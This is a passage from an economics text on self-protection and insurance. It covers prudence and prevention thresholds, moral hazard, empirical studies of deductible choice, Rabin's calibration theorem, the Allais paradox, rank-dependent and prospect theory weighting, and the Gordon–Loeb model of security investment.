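| Certainty equivalent, logarithmic utility | 127.5 | 124.6 | 186.6 | 188.1 |

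In the first case, prevention leaves the average and variance of wealth unchanged, but the person with logarithmic utility declines it. She would pay at most 27.4 to cut her average loss by 30. In the second case she accepts, and would pay up to about 6.5 to cut her average loss by 5.

In the first case, two changes in risk, one at the bottom of the range and one at the top, turn the lottery without prevention into the lottery with it. The first splits the 65% chance of ending up with 100 into a 35% chance of 70 and a 30% chance of 135, which keeps the average the same but adds risk. The second merges that 30% chance of 135 with the 35% chance of 200 into a 65% chance of 170, which keeps the average the same but reduces risk. The two changes add and remove equal variance, but the added risk is at lower wealth.

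Economists call dislike of such a shift downside risk aversion, or prudence. A prudent person who must add a fair coin toss for 30 to either a good year or a bad year adds it to the good one. Under expected utility, prudence corresponds to a positive third derivative of u, just as risk aversion corresponds to a negative second derivative. The logarithm has a positive third derivative, so someone with logarithmic utility declines Peter's offer. Anyone whose utility function has a negative third derivative would accept it, and someone with a quadratic utility function, whose third derivative is zero, would be indifferent. The degree of risk aversion does not affect these choices.

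In the second case prevention also makes the lottery more lopsided, but it nearly halves the variance, and for logarithmic utility the smaller variance matters more. Denuit and colleagues showed in 2016 that one can always split an increase in self-protection into an increase in downside risk and a remaining change. Someone averse to downside risk spends more on self-protection only if the remaining change is good enough to make up for the added downside risk.

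### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

Bruno Jullien, Bernard Salanié and François Salanié generalized this result in 1999. They showed that a more risk-averse person spends more on self-protection than a less risk-averse one if and only if the probability of loss that the less risk-averse person chooses is below a threshold. McGuire and colleagues had found a similar critical probability and used it to distinguish insurance from gambling. A more cautious homeowner will pay more for a lightning rod, because it reduces a small chance of a bad outcome. But a more cautious aspiring model will pay less for a lavish portfolio of photographs, which offers only a small chance of a good outcome.

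The threshold is easy to compute from the utility functions. When we compare the risk-neutral household, which spends 1,470, with the one that has logarithmic utility, the threshold is about 25%. This is far above the remaining 1.8% chance of fire, so the logarithmic household spends more. When we compare the logarithmic household with the one three times as risk-averse, the threshold is about 6% and the remaining chance of fire is 0.9%. The more risk-averse household again spends more, but the remaining chance is closer to the threshold.

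Louis Eeckhoudt and Christian Gollier found a simpler rule in 2005 for comparisons with a risk-neutral person. If the risk-neutral person is left with a loss probability of one half or more, everyone who is both risk-averse and prudent spends less than she does. Below one half, risk aversion pushes spending up and prudence pushes it down, and the rule gives no answer. Li and Dionne (2010), in *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited*, fill part of this gap. For people whose prudence falls with wealth, risk aversion raises spending above the risk-neutral level if

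−u‴/u″ ≤ (1 − 2p) / (pL),

where the left side measures prudence at the wealth left after a loss and p is the risk-neutral person's remaining probability. The right side involves no utility function, and Li and Dionne call it empirically verifiable. For the household with logarithmic utility, the condition holds at any p up to about 9%. Between there and 25% it is silent, although the household would still spend more than the risk-neutral one.

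These thresholds are hard to test on real choices. To compare two people's spending, a tester must know the loss probability that the less risk-averse person ended up with, which depends on that person's own choice, and a threshold that depends on both people's utility functions. Li and Dionne's condition only partly avoids the second problem, since the tester must still measure prudence. Peter adds that a probability means little without a time period. About 1.4 million burglaries in 142 million American homes in 2017 give an annual chance of just under 1%, but over the roughly 15 years that a burglar alarm lasts, the chance of at least one burglary is nearly 14% if the years are independent.

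George Sweeney and Randolph Beard defined one person as more cautious than another if she spends more on self-protection whatever the technology. They proved in 1992 that under expected utility no two people can be ranked in this way. For example, if someone with wealth of 200 is certain to lose 100 but can pay 5 for a 6% chance of avoiding the loss, a risk-neutral person would pay and one with logarithmic utility would not. If instead the chance of losing 100 is 5% and paying 6 removes it, the person with logarithmic utility would pay and the risk-neutral person would not. McGuire and colleagues proved that one can construct such a pair of offers for any two people whose utility functions differ.

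The effect of wealth also varies. If the household had 1,000,000 and the same house, it would spend only about 1,530 on prevention, close to the risk-neutral amount. Sweeney and Beard found that, when risk aversion falls with wealth, richer people spend less on prevention if the probability of loss is below a threshold and more if it is above. As with insurance, the effect also depends on whether richer people have more to lose. Peter's calculations suggest that spending on self-protection falls with income when the possible loss is fixed, but more plausibly rises when the assets at risk grow with income.

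All of this assumes that the household pays for prevention and bears the loss out of the same wealth. But someone who buys an alarm pays now, while a burglary may come years later. In 2009 Mario Menegatti modeled the payment and the loss in separate periods, so that paying no longer made the worst outcome worse. Risk aversion and prudence then both raise spending, as long as the loss probability is at most one half at the spending a risk-neutral person would choose. He also assumed that income net of prevention and average losses was the same in both periods, so nobody had a reason to save or borrow to even out income. Eeckhoudt and Gollier's results held again in a 2017 paper by Peter that let people save and borrow freely. A prudent person facing a future risk saves, which makes prevention less attractive because she has less to spend now and the loss would hurt her less. Menegatti's reversal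 therefore applies to people who cannot save or borrow, and probably not to most homeowners.

### When insurance replaces prevention and when it encourages it

Ehrlich and Becker studied how access to insurance affects prevention. They found that insurance and self-insurance are substitutes. The sprinklers raised the uninsured household's certainty equivalent by more than 2,200. If the household already has full cover, the sprinklers are worth at most the 1,000 that a fair insurer would take off the premium, and they cost 1,000.

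How insurance affects self-protection depends on the premium. Suppose the household buys full cover at a fair premium, and the insurer inspects the house and sets the premium to match the chance of fire. The household ends the year with w − e − p(e)L whether or not there is a fire. It bears no risk, so it minimizes the sum of prevention spending and the premium, as a risk-neutral household would. It spends 1,470 on prevention, down from 2,480 without insurance, and pays a premium of about 1,440.

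Now suppose the insurer cannot see the wiring and charges everyone the same premium. Spending on prevention then saves a fully insured household nothing, so it spends nothing, which is known as moral hazard. The chance of fire stays at 5% and the fair premium at 4,000, leaving the household with 96,000, compared with about 97,090 if the insurer could see its care. If the household instead bought no insurance and spent 2,480 on prevention, its certainty equivalent would be about 96,030. In this example, full cover that ignores care is therefore worth slightly less to the household than no cover.

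A deductible restores some of the incentive to prevent fires, because the household still pays part of the damage. But the deductible must be large to have this effect. If each 1,000 spent on prevention halves the chance of fire, the household will spend nothing until its deductible exceeds about 25,000.

The threshold results show when insurance can also increase prevention. A person with full cover at a fair premium that reflects her care behaves as if she were risk-neutral. Insurance therefore reduces her spending on prevention if, like the household, she would spend more than a risk-neutral person when uninsured, and raises it if she would spend less. Suppose the prevention in Peter's first case costs 28 instead of 30. An uninsured person with logarithmic utility declines it, since she would pay at most 27.4. With full cover, prevention cuts her premium from 65 to 35 and leaves her with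 137 instead of 135. She accepts because insurance has removed the outcome that put her off, in which she pays for prevention and suffers the loss anyway.

Loubergé and Dionne conclude that an insurer can encourage self-protection by linking the premium to the precautions it sees the buyer take. Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, tested Ehrlich and Becker's conclusions under a rival to expected utility, in which people distort probabilities but value each extra dollar equally. Peter reports that the conclusions held up. Whether insurance and prevention work together or against each other therefore does not depend on expected utility. It matters more whether the insurer can observe the buyer's care, and an insurer can check a sprinkler far more easily than whether someone leaves a pan on the stove.

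### What people do in experiments

There is little empirical research on self-protection, and most of it comes from the laboratory. Peter considers the lack of empirical work the biggest shortcoming of the literature.

In Krieger and Mayrhofer's 2017 experiment, more prudent participants chose less self-protection, as the theory predicts, and risk aversion had no effect. Masuda and Lee found the same in 2019, but their participants also violated expected utility, and probability weighting explained the choices better. In a study of real behaviour, Mayrhofer and Schmitz found that more prudent people were slightly less likely to get a flu vaccination, and that risk aversion was unrelated to vaccination.

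Lambregts, van Bruggen and Bleichrodt (2021) studied this decision indirectly, using insurance that may not pay. Suppose a policy costs 5 and covers a loss of 100 that has a 10% chance of happening, but the insurer pays only half of its claims. A buyer has a 5% chance of suffering the loss without a payout, and so losing both the 100 and the premium. Buying this policy is the same decision as paying 5 to cut the chance of loss from 10% to 5%. In their experiment, too, prudence reduced take-up. Risk aversion increased it, particularly when the probability of loss was below one half.

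The studies agree with one another and with the theory on prudence. They agree less on risk aversion, and those results are mostly weak evidence for or against expected utility, which allows a positive, negative or zero effect depending on the probabilities. The sharpest test is the stronger effect when the probability of loss is below one half, where risk aversion should favour prevention according to Eeckhoudt and Gollier's analysis. Masuda and Lee's finding is the hardest to reconcile with the theory, since it concerns how people treat probabilities and not just the shape of their utility functions. Han Bleichrodt has argued that people are too insensitive to differences between probabilities, and that this is a root cause of too little prevention against health risks. Someone who feels that 65% and 35% are much alike will pay little to move from one to the other, whatever her attitude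 to downside risk.

People may also misjudge their own future care. In *Does self-protection affect individuals’ insurance choice?*, Mouminoux, Plantier and Rullière (2024) let laboratory participants choose their insurance cover, with or without the option of reducing the probability of loss afterwards. Participants who knew they would have the option chose less cover, but those who deliberately took less cover did not then protect themselves more. Expected utility theory cannot account for this, because a person who maximises expected utility plans both decisions together and then carries out the plan.

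### Prevention by a different criterion

Firms often judge risk by how large their losses could be in a bad year, without specifying a utility function. Value-at-risk at 90% confidence is the smallest amount that losses have at most a 10% chance of exceeding. Tail value-at-risk at the same level is the average loss over the worst 10% of cases. Chong examines how a firm without market insurance should combine self-protection and self-insurance to minimise their total cost plus one of these two risk measures.

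Suppose the firm faces a single possible loss of size l with probability p, and measures its risk by value-at-risk at confidence level α. Value-at-risk is zero if p is at most 1 − α, and l otherwise. The firm therefore has two sensible ways to spend money. It can reduce the probability to exactly 1 − α, which brings value-at-risk to zero and leaves no reason to make the loss smaller, or it can leave the probability alone and reduce the size of the loss. Chong proves that the best choice is always one of these or no spending at all, even when doing one makes the other cheaper.

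In Chong's numerical example, the loss has size 1 and a probability of 30%, which the firm can cut to as little as 5%. At 70% confidence the firm does nothing. At 85% it cuts the probability to 15%, and at 90% to 10%, leaving the size of the loss at 1 in both cases. At 95% it would have to cut the probability to 5%, which costs too much, so it abandons self-protection, leaves the probability at 30%, and reduces the size of the loss to 0.93 instead.

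Tail value-at-risk equals p·l / (1 − α) when p is below 1 − α, and l when it is above. In the first range, the measure depends on probability times size, as an average loss does, so reducing either can be worthwhile. At 70% confidence, the firm in the example cuts the probability to 24% and the loss to 0.98. If the two kinds of protection share set-up costs, so that each makes the other cheaper, it cuts the loss further, to 0.94. At 80% confidence, though, it uses only self-insurance. The worst 20% of cases all contain the loss until the probability falls below 20%, so cutting the probability from 30% to 20% would not improve the measure.

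Under value-at-risk at 90%, a firm whose firewall has brought the chance of a break-in down to 10% sees no benefit in backups, even if a break-in would cost it ten times as much as before. Expected utility has no such cut-off, because any reduction in the probability or size of a loss raises it.

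## How households choose insurance deductibles

Home and car insurance policies usually offer a choice of deductibles, with a higher premium for a lower deductible. Arrow's theorem supports having a deductible but leaves its size to the buyer, so the choice shows how much a household will pay to avoid a small loss. Economists like these data because insurers' files contain almost everything needed to apply the theory: the options each customer was offered, the one they chose, and how often similar customers file claims.

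Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, studied a random sample of 50,000 customers of a large home insurer, all in one state and one year. They chose between deductibles of $1,000, $500, $250 and $100, and about 83% chose one below $1,000. Customers with a $500 deductible typically paid about $100 a year more than the $1,000 policy would have cost them. Only about 4% filed a claim during the year, so the lower deductible saved them about $20 a year on average, and they paid around five times the actuarially fair premium for the extra cover. A household with logarithmic utility and wealth of $100,000 would pay only about 16 cents above the fair premium to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500.

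Sydnor calculated how much risk aversion would justify such choices. He looked only at customers who had joined in the sample year, since older customers may simply have renewed. Of these 6,268 people, 3,791 chose a deductible of $500 or $250, and only three chose $100. For each of the 3,791, he calculated the lowest relative risk aversion that would make the choice worthwhile, assuming wealth of $1 million. The results were implausibly large for the vast majority, even when he assumed other levels of wealth or predicted each household's chance of a claim.

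Suppose a household has a 4.5% chance of a claim and can pay an extra premium of 100 to cut its deductible from 1,000 to 500. Under expected utility, a household with wealth of 1,000,000 would need a relative risk aversion of about 2,200 to accept, and one with 100,000 would need about 220. Logarithmic utility has a relative risk aversion of 1, and few economists would defend a value above 10.

### From a deductible to a coin toss

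A number like 2,200 means little until we see what else such a person would do. Suppose her absolute risk aversion A is the same at every level of wealth, which gives the utility function u(w) = −e^(−Aw), and suppose she just finds it worth paying 100 to avoid a 4.5% chance of losing 500. Then

e^(100A) = 0.955 + 0.045 × e^(500A),

and the solution is A ≈ 0.00586.

Her utility function implies that she would refuse a coin toss in which she loses 120 on tails, even if she wins a billion on heads. The function levels off as wealth rises and never gets above zero. If the units are chosen so that her present utility is −1, no prize can raise her utility by more than 1. Losing 120 lowers it to −e^(0.703), or about −2.02, a fall of 1.02.

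This version slightly overstates the buyer's risk aversion. A customer with a $500 deductible still pays the first $500 of any loss, so she loses either $100 or $600, compared with nothing or $1,000 under the higher deductible. The larger possible loss makes the extra cover more attractive, and A ≈ 0.0022 is enough to explain the purchase. But with that A she would refuse a coin toss between losing $320 and winning any sum at all, which is no more believable.

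### Rabin's calibration theorem

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that any concave utility function for total wealth, not just the exponential one, leads to absurdities like these. One consequence, given in *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2018), is that someone who, at any level of wealth, would reject an even chance of losing $10 or winning $10.10 must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum.

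Let r be the utility this person would lose if she lost $10. Since she rejects the small bet, winning $10.10 adds at most r. If she had already won $10.10, she would reject the bet again, so another $10.10 would add at most as much utility as the last $10 of her winnings did. By concavity, those last $10 added at most 10/10.10, or about 0.99, of the utility of the whole $10.10. Each further $10.10 therefore adds at most about 0.99 times as much as the one before. However much she wins, her total gain in utility never exceeds r + 0.99r + 0.98r + … = 101r.

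A similar argument applies to losses. Losing the first $20 lowers her utility by at least 2r, and each further $20 lowers it by at least 1.01 times as much as the previous $20. Losing $1,000, or fifty such steps, therefore lowers her utility by at least about 129r. She would reject a coin toss between that loss and a gain that raises her utility by at most 101r.

The theorem assumes that utility is a function of total wealth. Rejecting the small bet at a given level of wealth shows how sharply the utility curve bends there. Because the same curve applies to every decision, these bends compound like interest. Rabin concluded that expected utility cannot explain noticeable caution over small sums, since people do accept large bets on good terms.

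Barseghyan and colleagues offer one possible reply. People face many decisions over a lifetime, and a utility function for a single decision simplifies that larger problem. The same function need not apply to a horse race, which is over in minutes, and a home insurance policy, which runs for a year. The researchers consider it an open question how utility functions from different settings compare. Their reply protects the theory, but a theory that allows a new utility function for each kind of decision predicts much less.

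Another reply is that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to lotteries over outcomes of any kind, not only levels of total wealth. A person can satisfy all four axioms with a utility function for gains and losses that bends sharply near zero, and Rabin's argument then does not apply to her. But her choice between the same final outcomes may depend on how they are presented. Suppose she receives 1,000 and must then choose between giving back 500 and tossing a coin to give back all or nothing. She ends up with either 500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or nothing. She faces the same options if she receives nothing at first and must choose between a sure gain of 500 and a coin toss for 1,000. If only gains and losses matter to her, she may gamble in one case and take the sure amount in the other. An economist can accept this as a description of how people choose, but it is a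 poor basis for advising them.

### Other insurance markets

Some studies of insurance choices have found more support for expected utility. Charles Cicchetti and Jeffrey Dubin examined about 10,000 telephone customers in Colorado in 1990, who could pay around 45 cents a month to insure the wiring inside their homes. The chance of a fault was about 0.5% a month and a repair cost about $55, so the expected repair cost was about 27.5 cents a month. They concluded that the choices were remarkably consistent with expected utility. Barseghyan and colleagues are sceptical, for good reasons. Prices and repair costs barely varied, which makes it hard to tell one theory from another. Cicchetti and Dubin's model also included a direct preference for having insurance, which seems to explain much of the buying, and it classified 37% of the households as risk-loving.

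In a 2007 study of car insurance in Israel, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav assumed expected utility but let risk aversion vary among customers. About 18% of customers chose the low deductible. The estimated median absolute risk aversion was 0.0000073, but the mean was 0.0019. A customer at the median would accept a coin toss between losing 370 shekels and winning 371. If absolute risk aversion is constant, a customer at the mean would refuse a coin toss that risked 370 shekels, however large the prize. Expected utility can therefore fit these data, but only if a minority of customers are extraordinarily cautious.

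Jung and Jung (2025), in *Economics of Property Insurance*, inferred risk aversion from households' willingness to be insured at all. They matched almost 8.7 million American homeowners' contracts from a single year with estimates of each property's disaster risk, and estimated coefficients of risk aversion between 15 and 170, with a mean of 79. On average, 73% of the premium was a risk premium, the amount beyond the insurer's expected payout. Insurers must also pay agents, settle claims and hold capital, and to the extent that these costs remain in the risk premium, they make households look more risk-averse than they are.

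Households in Sydnor's data choose a deductible from a menu, whereas Jung and Jung assume that the insurer designs the contract so that owners keep looking after their houses. In their model, moral hazard costs about $7 a contract, or 0.7% of the risk premium, but deductibles and limits leave households bearing about 29% of expected losses. When they simulated a requirement that insurers cover losses in full, a large share of households lost their insurance altogether.

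Together, these studies make it doubtful that a curved utility function fully explains why people buy so much cover. People may also act as if a loss were more likely than it is. Laboratory experiments had pointed to distorted probabilities long before researchers had insurers' records to analyse.

### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices. In the first, option A gives 1 million for certain, while option B gives a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, option C gives an 11% chance of 1 million and option D gives a 10% chance of 5 million, and both otherwise give nothing. Many people choose A over B and D over C, a combination that expected utility theory cannot explain with any utility function.

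If receiving nothing has utility 0, choosing A over B means that u(1 million) exceeds 0.10 × u(5 million) + 0.89 × u(1 million), so 0.11 × u(1 million) exceeds 0.10 × u(5 million). Choosing D over C means the reverse, so no utility values satisfy both conditions.

It is easier to see which axiom fails if a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 decides the prize.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
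|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

A and B give the same prize as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and C and D also match each other on those tickets. On tickets 1 to 11, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. The independence axiom requires a person to ignore the part that two options have in common, so anyone who prefers A to B must prefer C to D. The contradiction does not depend on completeness, transitivity or continuity.

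Choosing A in the paradox resembles buying insurance, because it means giving up a 10% chance of an extra 4 million to remove a 1% chance of ending up with nothing. In the other pair, the chance of nothing is 89% or 90%, and the one-point difference hardly seems to matter.

### Weights in place of probabilities

Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982, keeps the utility function but replaces probabilities with decision weights. The theory ranks outcomes from worst to best, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and uses an increasing function π with π(0) = 0 and π(1) = 1. The worst outcome gets the weight π(p₁), the next gets π(p₁ + p₂) − π(p₁), and so on. The person chooses the lottery with the highest weighted sum of utilities. If π(p) = p, this is expected utility.

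Suppose a person's π turns 1% into 5%, 89% into 80% and 90% into 81%, and her utilities for nothing, 1 million and 5 million are 0, 1 and 1.2. Option A is worth 1. In option B, the 5 million gets a weight of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and the 1 million a weight of 0.81 − 0.05 = 0.76, so the option is worth 0.988 and she chooses A. Option C is worth 0.20 and option D is worth 0.19 × 1.2 = 0.228, so she chooses D. With the same utilities and undistorted probabilities, she would choose B and D. She chooses A and D because she gives five times as much weight to a rise from 0% to 1% in the chance of nothing as to a rise from 89% to 90%.

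Ranking the outcomes avoids a problem with simpler weights. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who made probability weighting famous in 1979, applied π to each probability separately. Suppose π(1/3) = 0.35 and, for simplicity, that value is proportional to money. A lottery paying 100, 99 or 98 with equal chances is then worth 0.35 × 297 ≈ 104, more than a sure 100, although it can never pay more than 100. Quiggin's weights always add up to one, which rules this out.

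Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory adds a second departure from expected utility. People value gains and losses relative to a reference point, often what they already have, instead of total wealth. The value function is concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses, which they called loss aversion. In their 1992 version, which adopts rank-dependent weights, a gain of y has value y^0.88 and a loss of y has value −2.25 × y^0.88. Rabin's theorem does not apply, because the value function starts again at the reference point for each decision.

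Prospect theory nevertheless only partly explains deductible choices. Using the 1992 figures, a 4.5% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 10.4%. If she counts the premium as a loss, the person deciding whether to pay 100 to avoid a 4.5% chance of losing 500 will pay at most about 38. That is well above the average loss of 22.50 but far less than 100. Loss aversion does not raise this amount, because every outcome is a loss and the factor 2.25 cancels. The convex curve for losses makes insurance less attractive.

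### Separating curvature from distorted probabilities

A household that pays a lot for a lower deductible might have a sharply curved utility function, or might act as if a claim were more likely than it is. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) showed how to distinguish these explanations using menus with three or more deductibles.

In their example, a household with a 5% chance of a claim pays a premium of $200 for a $1,000 deductible and would pay at most $50 more for a $500 deductible. This fits a household that has no risk aversion but treats the 5% chance as 10%. It also fits one that takes the 5% at face value and has an absolute risk aversion of 0.00222. The two would pay different amounts to cut the deductible further, from $500 to $250. The household that doubles the probability would pay $25, half as much as for the first cut, because it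 is insuring half as much money. The risk-averse household would pay only $18.61, because the extra it will pay to avoid risk falls more than proportionately as the deductible shrinks. The amounts a household will pay for successive cuts therefore reveal both the curvature of its utility function and its distortion of probabilities.

Barseghyan and colleagues used the first deductibles that 4,170 households chose after buying both home and car insurance from a large American insurer in 2005 or 2006. Each household chose one deductible for collisions, one for other losses to the car such as theft or hail damage ("comprehensive" cover), and one for the home. The researchers estimated each household's chance of a claim from well over a million yearly records. The table gives average premiums and claim chances. The average saving from a lower deductible is the chance of a claim times the cut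 in the deductible.

| | Collision | Comprehensive | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a claim in a year | 6.9% | 2.1% | 8.4% |
| Price of cutting the deductible from $1,000 to $500 | $41 | $23 | $74 |
| Average saving from that cut | $35 | $11 | $42 |
| Price of cutting it from $500 to $250 | $54 | $30 | $56 |
| Average saving from that cut | $17 | $5 | $21 |
| Households choosing $500 | 68% | 43% | 52% |
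| Households choosing less than $500 | 26% | 53% | 31% |

For collision cover, lowering the deductible from $1,000 to $500 costs little more than it saves on average, so most people's choice of $500 does not require much risk aversion. Lowering it from $500 to $250 costs more and protects half as much money, yet a quarter of households chose a deductible of $250 or below. This is especially hard to explain by the curvature of the utility function, because a risk-averse buyer should value each successive reduction less.

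When Barseghyan and colleagues fitted expected utility to these choices, they estimated absolute risk aversion at 0.0129. A person whose risk aversion stayed constant at that level would refuse a coin toss between losing $54 and winning any sum. When they also let households distort probabilities, without assuming any particular form for the distortion, the estimate fell to 0.00064. Households acted as if a 2% chance of a claim were about 8%, a 5% chance 11% and a 10% chance 16%. They distinguished between probabilities fairly well, adding nearly a full point of weight for each extra percentage point, but they seemed to start from a weight of about six points regardless of the risk.

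The models' predictions differ most when claims are rare or common. The next table gives the most a household would pay to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500 if the policy with the $1,000 deductible costs $200.

| Chance of a claim | Average saving | Expected utility, best fit | With distorted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 | $34 | $57 |
| 5% | $25 | $75 | $75 |
| 10% | $50 | $131 | $104 |
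| 12.5% | $63 | $154 | $114 |

When the chance of a claim is 5%, expected utility and a model with distorted probabilities predict that households will pay the same amount for a lower deductible, so data on such households alone cannot distinguish the two. Expected utility predicts that this amount rises too steeply with the risk. The data favoured a model with only distorted probabilities over one with only curved utility at the 1% significance level, but neither feature could be dropped entirely.

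Loss aversion can also distort probabilities if, as Botond Kőszegi and Rabin proposed, people measure losses against what they expected rather than what they had. A claim then hurts more because the person was hoping for none. A chance μ of a claim gets the weight μ + Λμ(1 − μ), where Λ measures loss aversion. If Λ is set so that 5% counts as 11%, then 2% counts as 4.5% and 10% as 21.6%, whereas the estimated weights are 8% and 16%. The curve is too steep and falls to zero with the probability. Disappointment aversion, in which people dislike falling short of the lottery's certainty equivalent, fits the estimates poorly for the same reasons. Barseghyan and colleagues therefore rejected each as the sole explanation and favoured probability weighting, with a shape close to Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 proposal.

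The distortion stayed about the same in every check they ran, whether they allowed preferences to differ between households, allowed for unobserved differences in risk, or removed customers with high deductibles to test for moral hazard. Their estimates of the utility function's curvature were less stable. With constant relative risk aversion and average wealth of $33,000, the coefficient fell to 0.37 in one version and 0.21 in another, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility. These menus evidently contain little information about how people value large sums.

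Barseghyan and colleagues' model leaves much of the behaviour unexplained. It includes random errors in judging each option, and their simulated choices with and without those errors matched only about half the time, although they were usually within one step on the menu. In the model, a household with a 5% chance of a claim would pay at most $75 for the lower deductible, while Sydnor's customers, with a slightly smaller chance, typically paid about $100. His customers may have been more cautious or more error-prone than the households Barseghyan and colleagues studied. Outside insurance, Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers reported in 2010 that probability weighting also explains bets on American horse races better than the curvature of utility does.

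Which explanation is right matters in practice. In their 2018 survey, Barseghyan and colleagues consider a regulator who knows what people pay for full cover of a $10,000 loss with a 5% chance, and wants to predict demand if every policy must have a $2,500 deductible. Suppose a household with constant absolute risk aversion would pay up to $1,500 for full cover. If the curvature of its utility function explains the whole $1,500, it would pay about $1,340 for the policy with the deductible. If it treats the 5% chance as 10%, less curvature is needed to explain the $1,500, and it would pay about $1,220. In that case, a regulator who assumed expected utility would overestimate demand.

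### Mistakes, menus and good advice

Deductible choices cannot reveal whether people distort probabilities that they know or are wrong about them. A household that believes its chance of a claim is 11% when it is 5% makes the same choice as one that knows the true figure but gives it a weight of 11%. Wrong beliefs, unlike distorted weights, are compatible with expected utility. Barseghyan and colleagues point out that the distinction matters for policy but not for predicting such choices. There is a good case for telling people their true risks if they are mistaken about them, but the information will change little if they already know the risks and distort them.

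The menu of deductibles may also influence some choices. Nearly 80% of a million flood policies in Florida had the lowest deductible available, $500, although customers could choose up to $5,000. *Deductible Choice in Flood Insurance* covers 252,280 policies in high-risk areas between 2013 and 2019, when the maximum deductible rose from $5,000 to $10,000. Most homeowners kept the default. A deductible chosen without thought reveals little about attitudes to risk. Both Sydnor, and Barseghyan and colleagues, reduced this problem by studying new customers, but new customers may also accept whatever an agent suggests or avoid the highest and lowest options.

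Low deductibles look worse when households don't claim every covered loss. *Modeling the 'Pseudodeductible' in Insurance Claims Decisions*, by Braun, Fader and colleagues, describes homeowners who report a loss only if it exceeds the deductible by some margin. Such a household pays for a $500 deductible but acts as if it had a larger one, so it gets less than the full value of its extra premium.

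A shortage of cash gives some households a better reason to choose a low deductible. Jung and Jung cite Federal Reserve surveys in which 48% of American adults could not cover an unexpected $2,000 expense from savings. A model based on total wealth treats a house as if it were cash. But at a 4.5% chance of a claim, paying an extra $100 in premium to avoid $500 of deductible is worthwhile only if losing that $500 would hurt as much as an ordinary loss of about $2,200. That might be true of a family that would miss a mortgage payment, but it is hardly true of everyone who could borrow the money for a few months, even at a high interest rate.

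People may also pay for peace of mind. Expected utility can include this by counting worry as part of the outcome, just as it can count a gambler's enjoyment of suspense. But without separate evidence of the worry, this approach can explain any choice.

Expected utility theory is easier to defend as advice than as a description of how people choose. Savage himself chose A and D when he first met Allais's problem. He then rewrote it as a table of numbered tickets, saw that the two pairs differed only on tickets that should not matter, and decided that preferring D to C had been a mistake. But Paul Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that arguments for and against the independence axiom did little to change people's answers. Someone who still prefers A and D after seeing the table may be rejecting the axiom rather than misreading the problem, so calling her confused is not enough to defend the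 axiom.

The case against low deductibles does not depend on that dispute. If a household takes the $1,000 deductible and saves the $100 difference in premium each year, it will have $2,000 after 20 years. With a 4.5% chance of a claim each year, it should expect to spend about $450 of that on the extra $500 per claim. It would lose money only if it made five or more claims, which has about a 1 in 600 chance. This long-run reasoning works well here because the household can afford to lose $500 several times, but it does not justify leaving the house itself uninsured against fire.

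## How much a firm should spend on computer security

A firm that buys a firewall is like a household that replaces its old wiring. It pays now, whatever happens, to make a loss less likely. Most economic models of computer security assume that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average result. This assumption removes the main complications of self-protection and leaves the question of what share of its expected losses from break-ins the firm should spend on preventing them.

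### The Gordon–Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents the standard model, in which a firm has one set of information to protect, such as a customer list or a website. The information's vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing beyond its existing precautions. L is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the probability of an attack, which the firm cannot change. The expected loss without further spending is therefore vL.

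If the firm spends z, the probability that an attack succeeds falls to S(z, v), the breach probability function. Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers this probability, but by less than the dollar before. Enough spending brings it as close to zero as the firm likes, but never all the way. The firm chooses z to maximise its expected saving less the cost:

[v − S(z, v)]·L − z.

It should stop when the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

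Suppose v is 0.4, L is 1,000,000, and S = 0.4 / (1 + z/100,000). The last column of the table is the firm's spending plus its remaining expected loss.

| Spending | Breach probability | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 50,000 | 26.7% | 266,700 | 316,700 |
| 100,000 | 20% | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| 200,000 | 13.3% | 133,300 | 333,300 |
| 300,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 400,000 |

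The best amount is 100,000, a quarter of the original expected loss, and it halves the probability of a breach. The total of spending and expected loss changes slowly around this point, so a firm that spends half the best amount is only about 17,000 worse off, and one that spends double is about 33,000 worse off. This is reassuring because nobody knows v or L precisely.

The model is the self-protection problem with a straight-line utility function. If u(w) = w and an attack is certain to come, the firm's expected utility is

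S·(w − z − L) + (1 − S)·(w − z) = w − z − S·L,

which differs from Gordon and Loeb's objective only by a constant. An extra dollar is worth the same to the firm with or without a breach, so prudence plays no part. Gordon and Loeb consider risk neutrality reasonable for most security decisions, but they exclude catastrophic losses, for which they think it unrealistic. They also leave out any response by the attacker.

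### Which systems to protect

Gordon and Loeb worked out the best spending for two families of breach functions:

S = v / (αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1),

where α is positive and β is at least 1. Both numbers measure how well security spending works. The example above belongs to the first family, with α = 1/100,000 and β = 1. In that family, a firm should spend nothing on a system with very low vulnerability, and more on a system the more vulnerable it is.

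In the second family, very vulnerable systems are hard to protect. With the same α, spending 100,000 cuts a breach probability of 40% to 16%, but one of 90% only to 81%. If the possible loss is 1,000,000, the firm should spend nothing on a system whose vulnerability is below about 3% or above about 89%. Gordon and Loeb's example of highly vulnerable information is the news that a firm is trying to sell one of its businesses. This news can leak from so many places that even mild protection may cost too much.

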